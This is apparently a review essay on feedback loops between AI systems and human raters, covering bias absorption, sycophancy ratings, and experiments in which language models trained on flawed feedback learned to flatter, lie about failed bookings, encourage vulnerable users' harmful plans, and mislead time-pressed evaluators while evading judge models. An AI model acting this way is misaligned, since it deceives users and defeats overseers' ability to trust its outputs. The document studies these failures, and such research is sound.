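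Another 50 people then judged faces alongside the biased classifier. In 150 initial trials alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer to the same faces, and could change theirs. They switched in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed. Their first answers also became more biased, even though they gave these before seeing the AI's answer for that set. On average, 56.3% of these first answers were "more sad", a large effect by the usual standards of psychology (Cohen's d of 0.84, meaning 0.84 standard deviations). The bias grew with each block of trials.

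Other groups saw answers from people instead of the AI, or received false information about where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" answers in the first block | "More sad" answers in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | No reliable change (51.5% on average) | No reliable change |

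People absorbed more bias when the answers came from the AI, whose answers were more biased than other people's. They also absorbed more when they believed the answers came from an AI. If they thought the AI was better than they were at reading faces, it was sensible to learn from it.

This is rater change, since exposure to the AI altered how people judged new material, but it is less clear whether it was conditioning. The AI said "sad" about 65% of the time, so it would agree more often with people who answered "sad" than with people who answered "happy". If agreement is pleasant, it could have reinforced answering "sad". But learning from a supposed expert would produce the same result. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing another group the same AI answers without asking them to answer first, so that the AI never agreed or disagreed with them.

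An experiment with images suggests that exposure alone can change people's choices. Researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants repeatedly picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and genders. They then viewed some of the generated images for 1.5 seconds at a time and repeated the task. They chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. Participants made no choices during the exposure, so the images could not have rewarded any. However, some participants may have taken the images as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted, and the second test came straight after the exposure, so it could not show whether the effect lasted.

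In a further experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots moving from left to right. One algorithm overestimated it by about 25 points. After 30 trials with this algorithm, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 at the start. Another 50 people who worked only with this algorithm for five blocks of trials developed an average bias of five points. People's bias was therefore much smaller than the algorithm's, but it grew with practice.

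Working with an accurate algorithm had the opposite effect, reducing people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them much more than the biased one, but by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally. Asking raters whether a system has changed their judgement could therefore miss the influence of a biased system.

Glickman and Sharot describe their results as a feedback loop, but they tested only one pass through it. They trained the AI on one group's answers and showed that it biased a second group, but they didn't train another AI on the second group's answers. They also leave open whether the bias lasts. Even so, the result helps explain how people could begin to approve a system's errors. Someone who has learned to see faces as sadder than they are will mark more of the AI's "sad" answers as correct.

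### Ratings of sycophantic replies

People could rate flattering or agreeable replies more highly without having changed, so whether they do is a separate question. In an early finding from 2023, as summarised in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that people's choices between replies can favour those that agree with the user, even when those replies are no more truthful. Sharma and colleagues also built tests to check, for example, whether a model drops a correct answer when the user questions it, or judges a piece of writing more kindly when the user claims to have written it.

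*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the preference in two experiments on personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that sided with either that person or the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

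| Difference between sycophantic and critical replies | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

The 9% difference in quality amounts to about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the imagined conflicts, participants gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted what most people thought of the situation, and so was worse by that standard. Participants described the sycophantic and critical AIs as objective or fair at about the same rate, so they seem to have taken the sycophantic AI's agreement as a sound assessment rather than as flattery.

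One weakness of both experiments is that they compared support with criticism. Users may give low ratings to a chatbot that calls their behaviour unacceptable because it is unpleasant, which would not show that people prefer flattery to a balanced reply.

These results may also reflect both exploited bias and rater change. Most people like to hear that they were right, and a system can exploit that in a single reply. But the sycophantic replies also made people more certain that they were right before they gave their ratings, and a person whom the AI has just convinced will naturally think its verdict was a good one. This is the risk, raised by the mathematical models, that an answer influences its own rating. There is weak evidence that this influence was not the main cause of the higher ratings. Sycophancy raised people's belief that they were right about twice as much in the imagined conflicts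 as in the real ones, yet it raised the quality ratings by the same percentage in both.

The journal *Science* published a later version in March 2026, also called *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It reports the same preference for sycophantic replies and adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants. In the new experiment, the researchers told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from another person. Sycophantic replies increased people's belief that they were right by 43% and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 21%, and the effect was stronger among those who considered the adviser objective. The supposed source made no significant difference to either result. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, by contrast, people absorbed more bias from answers that they attributed to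 an AI. Perhaps people expect a machine to be better at judging faces but not at judging quarrels.

Naveed and Fain's experiments suggest a limit to what can be gained by making a model more sycophantic. They tested four versions of one language model, GPT-5.4-mini, including a baseline with no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful. The mildly sycophantic version could raise concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic version was told to agree and validate even at the expense of the facts.

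The versions differed widely on standard tests. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the baseline 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. On one set of opinion questions, the baseline already agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective version and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one.

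In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. In the other, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them using the AI's feedback. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three, and as less trustworthy than the baseline. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline.

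If that result holds up, training on ratings would push a model away from the objective style but probably wouldn't push it much beyond the baseline. A default model that agrees as often as this one may already get most of the approval that agreement can bring. However, each study had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference as small as the one Cheng and colleagues found. Raters might also come to want more praise once they got used to the baseline's level, which a single session couldn't show.

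The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. Those who talked to the objective version were more likely than baseline users to become less confident, which may be what should happen in a good discussion of a contested policy. In the writing study, people who used the objective version expanded their emails more than those who used the mildly sycophantic one. They gave the objective version lower ratings, although the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly.

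### How agreement can make people more certain

A rater who starts out unsure can become certain of a wrong answer if the AI keeps supplying examples that fit it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence. Such a person updates their belief in a hypothesis $h$ after seeing an example $d$ by Bayes' rule:

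$$p(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$$

The rule works if the example comes from the world. But a sycophantic AI chooses an example that fits the hypothesis the person has just stated, and the person treats it as independent evidence.

Suppose someone is looking for a rule about sets of three numbers. A narrow rule allows ten sets, and a broad rule allows those ten and 90 others. The person thinks the two rules are equally likely and guesses the narrow one. The AI replies with one of the ten sets. If the AI had picked at random from the sets the true rule allows, the probability of getting that set would be one in ten under the narrow rule and one in a hundred under the broad one. A person who assumes this should raise their belief in the narrow rule from 50% to 91%, and to 99% after a second such example. But the AI would have given the same kind of example even if the narrow rule were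 false.

Half of such people would guess the broad rule and receive examples of it. After the first example, the average belief in the narrow rule across everyone is still exactly 50%, so the group as a whole has learned nothing, although many of its members have become much more certain.

In an experiment by Batista and Griffiths, 557 people had three rounds to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many other rules fit. When the AI gave random examples of the true rule, 29.5% of people found it, compared with 8.4% when the AI chose examples to confirm the person's guess and 5.9% with an ordinary chatbot given no instructions about which examples to give. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic versions did.

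Raters can change in this way without any reward. A person who has become certain of the wrong rule will sincerely mark a correct answer as a mistake. Unlike a taste for praise, this error could be corrected by one good counterexample, if the person trusts it.

### Repeated use over days and weeks

Most of the experiments on ratings lasted a single session, so they cannot show whether people's standards change with repeated exposure. Two studies from 2026 followed people who used the same chatbot repeatedly.

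Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report the longer experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the person might be acting unwisely, so that uncritical support could do harm. All three AIs ran on the same fixed version of GPT-4o and started each conversation without memory of earlier ones, so changes in ratings could not have come from model updates or from information stored about the person.

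People found the sycophantic AI more helpful than the neutral AI and felt better after talking to it. The neutral AI offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second step removed any validating language from its replies. This makes the comparison fairer than one with a critical AI.

If exposure makes people approve of flattery more, as in the earlier simulation, ratings of a sycophantic AI should rise from session to session even though the AI stays the same. People did feel increasingly understood by both the neutral and the sycophantic AI, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. But their mood afterwards and their certainty about their own views did not rise. Neither did ratings of how helpful the conversations were, the measure most like a thumbs-up, which were higher for the sycophantic AI from the start. That looks more like exploited bias than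 rater change, at least over three weeks. However, participants picked their topics from a fixed list and may have used up the ones they most wanted to talk about, which could have hidden a small increase.

People who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. The neutral group felt more understood by other people than by their AI by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the narrower gap accounts for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. They interpret this to mean that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends.

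That would be an important kind of rater change, in which participants applied the altered standard to people instead of to the AI. But the sycophantic AI's advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of others. If participants followed it, their conversations with friends may actually have become worse, and the lower ratings would be accurate. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have needed everyone to judge the same interactions, such as recordings of two strangers talking. They had also preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result is less secure than one for a main hypothesis.

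Several of their other results were negative. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic AI did not make people less intellectually humble or more inclined to think themselves better than average. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not increase how much they blamed the other person in a conflict.

Participants' preferences about where to go for advice changed less. On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic group came 0.37 points closer than the neutral group to treating the AI and their friends and family as equally good sources. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks. It matters for the feedback loop because returning users supply more of the data. But the researchers scheduled and paid for the conversations, so the study doesn't show whether the AI's support alone would have brought people back.

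In another of their experiments, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the style they most wanted to continue with, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who trained a model on such choices would be training it to make people feel understood, and might mistake that for usefulness.

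The second study followed people for a shorter time but found a clearer rise in ratings. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of its earlier conversations with the person, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information.

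Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness both rose by about 0.14 points per session, or nearly 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth. Feelings of closeness rose by a similar amount. The rise was about the same in all three groups, so people came to think more highly of a chatbot even when it had learned nothing about them. The analysis included only people who completed all five days, so dissatisfied users leaving during the study cannot explain the trend.

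People rated the chatbot's responses just as appropriate on the fifth day as on the first. If exposure had made them generally more lenient, this rating should have risen too. They may instead have become fonder of the chatbot while judging its replies much as before. Developers mostly collect ratings of individual replies, so a user's warmer opinion of the assistant would affect training only if it changed which replies they approved of.

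The improvement may also have reflected better conversations. People may have learned to ask better questions, or some days' topics may have suited the chatbot better than others. A second group that started on day five, with the same topic, would have helped distinguish these explanations from a change in standards. The study also had no group without AI, which makes some other changes hard to interpret. By the end, for example, participants found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with chatbots and to seek care or friendship from them.

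Memory had no significant effect on closeness, competence or usefulness. People revealed more about themselves as the days passed, and the number of disclosures rose fastest when the chatbot had memory. This memory consisted of summaries, and nothing in the design made the chatbot favour whatever the user had approved of, so the result does not rule out an effect from systems that do adapt to approval.

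The two studies had different results on whether ratings of usefulness rise with exposure. They used different models, topics and questions, and the rise over five days could be an early effect that levels off. Neither tested conditioning, because the chatbots did not become kinder in response to a good rating or colder in response to a bad one.

### What follows for paid annotators

The participants in these experiments were paid, but most were judging replies to problems they had or imagined having. Annotators usually judge replies to strangers, so they have less reason to enjoy the flattery and less opportunity to grow close to the chatbot. The findings about feeling understood may hardly apply to them.

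Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces is closer to an annotator's work. Participants repeatedly answered a fixed question that had a correct answer, and could earn a bonus for performing well, but they still absorbed the AI's bias. An annotator's judgement could shift in a similar way after seeing a model's suggested labels before confirming them, or after reading thousands of answers from one model. This shift would have little effect on choices between two answers with the same slant, but it would matter more when only one answer has it, such as when a developer compares the current model with a different one.

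None of these experiments followed the same annotators across successive versions of a model and had them judge some of the same answers each time.

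## Experiments that trained language models on exploitable feedback

People may absorb an AI's errors and reward its flattery, but this affects training only if a model learns to exploit it. To test whether models do, researchers in two 2024 experiments trained them on feedback with a known weakness. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, some of whom approved of harmful replies. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to win approval for their answers, then had people under time pressure judge whether the answers were right.

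### Rounds of thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. Each round of the experiment had four steps.

1. The model talked to simulated users. Another language model had written about 130,000 opening situations, so the model never met the same one twice in a run.
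2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers gave a thumbs-up to the sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings and a thumbs-down to the sixteenth with the lowest.
4. They trained the model on both sets of conversations.

The updated model then started the next round. Once ratings levelled off, the researchers tested the highest-rated version, which a developer would probably release.

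This feedback was more precise than real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reply only had to rank above most others to get a thumbs-up from the simulated user, so even a slight preference for encouragement could produce one. Most real users would not leave a rating over such small differences.

The experiment had four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
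| Therapy talk | Wants to drink, gamble, steal or the like, and rates encouragement highly | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | Dislikes errors, and cannot see that the booking tool always fails | To claim success, ignore the failure, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoys it if they do | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
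| Political questions | Is liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right, and likes agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medication from the pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. Some of what the models learned carried over to other settings. For example, a model trained only to give advice on actions also lied consistently about bookings.

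The booking setting made it unusually easy for the model to discover lying as a strategy. Its instructions stated that users would not know about an error unless the model mentioned it. Every booking also failed, so the model could never earn a better rating by completing one.

### Targeting one user in fifty

Because few people want a therapist to encourage their gambling, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom wanted honest advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with memory might keep. The notes implied that exploitable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

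Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sound advice. It treated exploitable users about as badly when they were rare as when they were common.

An example with invented ratings shows why. Suppose exploitable users rate encouragement 8 and sound advice 3, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 7. If 2% of users are exploitable, the average rating is 6.92 when everyone gets sound advice and 2.12 when everyone gets encouragement. It is 7.02 when only the exploitable users get encouragement and the rest get sound advice. Compared with giving everyone sound advice, a developer would see the average rise by 0.1, although ratings in the affected conversations rose by five points.

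In another version, the notes on the two groups differed only in the users' favourite colour, and the model still learned to encourage those who liked red. The notes therefore did not need to describe anyone as gullible. Similarly, when a light signals that pressing a bar will bring food, animals learn to press mostly while the light is on.

When the opening situations were identical for both groups, the model had to infer from the conversation whether a user was exploitable. Half the users in this version were. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others. It would probably have risked harmful behavior less often if exploitable users had been rare. With the invented ratings above, encouraging a user raises the model's expected rating only if that user is more likely than not to be exploitable.

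In a post about the experiment, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of exploitable users matters more than their share of all users, because a model only needs enough examples to learn from. For a chatbot with ten million raters, 2% would be 200,000 people. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that malicious raters can have a similar effect. With a small amount of feedback from ordinary accounts, they can make a model spread false information to all its users.

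If the assistant has some information about each user, the fourth link no longer requires most users to drift the same way. It only requires a recognisable group to drift together, and the assistant can then flatter that group without annoying anyone else.

### What the usual tests missed

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Scores often hardly changed, even for models trained entirely on exploitable users. When 2% of the therapy users had been exploitable, the model scored the same as before training. The test questions contained no sign of a vulnerable user to cue the bad behavior. The researchers guessed in an online discussion that adding the character notes to the test questions would reveal much more of it.

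More specific tests have appeared since. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. They measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. These tests are much closer to the problem, but ordinary participants might not trigger behaviour that a model shows only to a small group. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) directly addresses how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

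The models' written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with 10% exploitable users to explain its motives in private before replying. It occasionally wrote about exploiting the user, but nearly always justified harmful advice as good for them. In an extreme example, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user, according to the notes about him, but only one of 20 replies advised him not to take it. The researchers had never trained the model's reasoning directly, and do not know whether it reflects what produced the replies.

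### Safety data and judge models

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. The examples had little effect on harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. They did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

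The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving the judge a simple instruction, a long list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples in training. The judges often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to claim false success. The model instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, so that the user would give up on booking. The judge did not flag this, even though its input included the failed bookings and its instructions described hiding errors as deceptive. Users would eventually have discovered that a trip had not been booked, but might never have noticed that the assistant had talked them out of one.

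The judge failed in therapy talk for a different reason. It detected most harmful conversations, and by the end it was rejecting nearly all of them. But among the milder conversations that remained, slightly more encouraging replies still got higher ratings. Williams and colleagues think the model extrapolated from these small differences to the extreme behaviour that the judge had filtered out. If so, developers have to correct the direction ratings push the model, as well as delete the worst examples.

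That may be difficult, because some of what these users reward is harmless. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) analysed what led exploitable users to give higher ratings. Those who wanted encouragement rated replies lower for hedging and deflection, and higher for asking questions. A filter for harm would not remove these preferences. The paper also found that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on how researchers design the setting.

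### Answers that people wrongly approved

Wen and colleagues used real people as evaluators. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, all experienced readers, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The average passage was about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far too long to read in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write tests for it. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

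The researchers trained small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. For reading, they used two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgements of arguments in this kind of task. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests.

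| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Mistaken judgements, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so people were accepting more wrong answers to the same questions. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes when judging the trained models, so the effect did not come from a few careless people.

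The trained reading model invented plausible-sounding evidence and kept to one line of argument. Before training, it had sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and better at passing simple tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

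When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. So the imperfect rewards were an important cause of the problem.

### Changed raters or better-disguised errors?

The result that Wen and colleagues describe as a weakening of people's ability to evaluate seems to reflect better-disguised errors rather than a change in the evaluators themselves. Each evaluator judged answers from both the original and trained models without knowing which was which, and never saw the same question twice. If exposure to the trained model's answers had lowered their standards, they should have become more lenient towards both models. They also tried at least as hard with the trained model, spending 558 seconds on each of its programs compared with 540 on the original's.

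The study could still have missed a gradual change that affected judgements of both models equally. The researchers could have looked for one by checking whether evaluators accepted more of the original model's errors late in the study than early on.

Neither experiment contains the full loop.

| Link | Williams and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Some outputs please raters apart from quality | Yes, because the researchers gave the simulated users such preferences | Yes, in that people approved wrong answers with convincing arguments |
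| The pleasure follows their approval or use | No, because ratings bring the simulated users nothing | No, because evaluators earned money for accuracy |
| Their later judgements change | No, although a user's mood can change in the advice setting | The study did not test this |
| The changed judgements enter training | Ratings enter every round, but the rules behind them stay the same | No, because training ended before people judged the answers |

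The advice setting comes closest to having the model influence its rater. When a user asks whether to try smoking, the assistant's first reply affects whether they do. Users who try it have a good time and tend to rate the next reply higher. Training scores the whole conversation, so the first reply gets credit for that higher rating. This gives the model an influence incentive, which it learned to act on.

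But the user's rule for rating never changes, and the good mood ends with the conversation. Williams and colleagues also decided in advance that the harmful action would be enjoyable, which they admit is unrealistic. They call what their models learned "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people.

### When the honest route is closed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a serious objection to Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. They examined the code and found that the reward model was not given the passage. It scored the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it against the passage. Carroll also worked on the experiment with simulated users.

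The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage. According to Chandna and colleagues, about 86–88% of these excerpts did not contain enough information to determine the right answer, so the model could do little except guess and argue well.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy improved little, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, and the older model or its instructions probably contributed to the decline.

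Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often cannot check everything either. That is reasonable to study, and their own evaluators could not read the whole passage. But their paper described the training as standard and did not mention that the model saw so little of the text.

The critics did not repeat the test with people, so we do not know whether people would catch more of the model's errors. A model that is right 72% of the time could still produce persuasive arguments for its wrong answers. The programming result is better supported. Training truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

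The dispute also helps to interpret the experiment with simulated users. There too, the model had no honest way to earn a high rating from some users, because every booking failed and exploitable therapy users disliked sound advice. A model that can raise its score by being right may learn to do that instead. A model trained on programming questions can often improve its score honestly, but it has very little room to do so when a user wants approval for a bad decision.

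### Unrealistic users, short conversations and newer models

Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated users do not represent people in general, but argue that a small exploitable minority is enough and that such people plausibly exist. Real users enjoy validation, rate replies before the consequences arrive, and cannot always see what a chatbot has done. The argument is strongest for therapy talk, where the researchers tested a 2% minority, and more speculative for the advice setting. They also cited Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence from real people, but that evidence is weaker now that the experiment's reading results are in doubt.

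Simulated users can also be too predictable. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes training agents with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user's replies varied little, the agent earned high rewards in training but was less robust in tests with other models. Some of the harmful strategies in Williams and colleagues' experiment may likewise have suited the quirks of a particular simulated rater. More varied simulated users would probably slow the learning of such strategies, but would not remove the reward for telling people what they want to hear.

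The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. They expect better training methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective.

The models were small and are now old. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters. They argue that stronger training methods would only make models better at exploiting flawed feedback. The results with Llama 3.1 are a reason for caution about that argument, because a stronger model may also be better at earning its reward honestly.

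Later experiments show that newer models still exploit weak graders. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan research on AI alignment. Each learned from a grader about as capable as itself, while a stronger model acted as the expert. The expert's ratings rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps as the models learned to exploit the weaker grader. At its peak, Qwen3-8B had gained only 8% of the improvement that training directly on the expert's ratings could produce, and Haiku 4.5 had gained 39%.

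Ye and Benton recovered the full improvement by repeatedly retraining the grader on fresh ratings from the expert. This took a third as many expert ratings as direct training for Qwen3-8B, and a tenth as many for Haiku 4.5. But their expert was a fixed model, so its preferences could not change as it read more stories, as a human expert's might.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that misalignment can emerge when language models compete for an audience. The general finding that models exploit weaknesses in their feedback therefore no longer depends on the two experiments from 2024. However, the evidence that a model can learn to single out a vulnerable minority still comes mainly from experiments with small models and simulated users.

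Researchers could also adapt Williams and colleagues' method to study how raters change. The same simulated users would return each round, and they would like flattery more the more of it they had received. Researchers could then test whether a model learns to increase users' liking for flattery, even if doing so lowers its early ratings.

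## Evidence from recommendation and other ranking systems in use

Recommendation systems learned from returning users long before chatbots did. Shops, video sites and social networks record what people click on, train a system on those clicks and let it choose what people see next. What people see may change what they click on later. Researchers can study this loop in ordinary life over months or years, which they can rarely do with chatbots. But a click is a poorer sign of approval than a rating, since people also click on things they dislike.

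### How a feed learns from its user

Suppose a man who likes gardening opens X, formerly Twitter. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, users of such a platform write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred. The platform therefore has to choose which posts to show him, and does so roughly as follows.

1. It removes clearly illegal posts and gathers a set of candidates, many of them from accounts he follows.
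2. A model predicts how he would respond to each candidate. In April 2023, Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.
3. The platform combines the predictions into a score, puts the highest-scoring posts first and inserts advertisements.
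4. The man scrolls past two posts about roses, replies to an angry one about a ban on garden bonfires, and follows its author.
5. His actions become training data, and the new follow changes the next set of candidates.

A common way to combine the predictions is a weighted sum,

$$\text{score} = w_1 P(\text{reply}) + w_2 P(\text{repost}) + w_3 P(\text{linger}) + \dots$$

where the company chooses the weights. The man's next feed will probably contain more angry posts, whether he enjoyed the argument or regretted it. So far he need not have changed at all, because the system may only have found out what he was always likely to reply to.

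Timing and contingency are less of a problem in this loop than in chatbot training, because the man's reply soon affects his own feed. If he finds the angry posts rewarding, they could reinforce his replies.

### Likes as a reward for posting

People who write posts get a more obvious reward, in the form of likes. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested whether likes reinforce posting much as food reinforces a rat's lever pressing. The study analysed just over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three discussion forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

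Their model comes from research on how fast animals choose to respond. Posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means going without likes. A simplified version gives the cost of leaving a gap of length $\tau$ before the next post as

$$\text{cost}(\tau) = \frac{C}{\tau} + \bar{R}\,\tau$$

where $C$ is how much effort posting takes and $\bar{R}$ is the average rate at which likes arrive. The cost is lowest when $\tau = \sqrt{C/\bar{R}}$, so if likes arrive four times as fast, the best gap is half as long. In the full model, people have to learn the reward rate. After each post they compare the likes they got with what they expected, and adjust both their estimate and their pace.

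For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model explained the gaps between posts better than a model in which each person posted at a steady rate regardless of likes. Gaps were about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when the model's estimate of the reward rate was high rather than low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%.

These figures alone don't show that the likes caused the posting. A gardener, for example, may post more often in May than in November because she has more to photograph, and get more likes because the pictures are better. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. Each post received a random number of likes, from 0–9 in one half of the session and 10–19 in the other, so better memes could not explain a difference in posting. The researchers also varied which half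 came first. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce. Participants may still have taken the likes as a sign that others wanted more memes, which would give them a reason to post in addition to the reward.

In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) found that likes only partly explain how often people post. They compared seven models of posting by 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined reward learning with habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace whatever the response, and fitted the data better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Reward learning was still needed to explain why people tended to post sooner after getting more likes than usual, since simulated users who didn't learn from likes showed no such tendency.

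Frequent posters relied more on habit, so their posting may depend less than most people's on the likes they are getting now. Turner and colleagues found no relationship between reward learning and wellbeing, so the results do not show that people who respond more to likes are worse off.

Other people give the likes, but the platform's ranking determines how many people see each post and so influences how large a reward it earns. However, these studies measured how often people posted, which can increase without any change in what they consider good.

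### Likes and shares for outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage, using 26,000 tweets that people had labelled. They then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's US Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The others had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane, and were generally less interested in politics.

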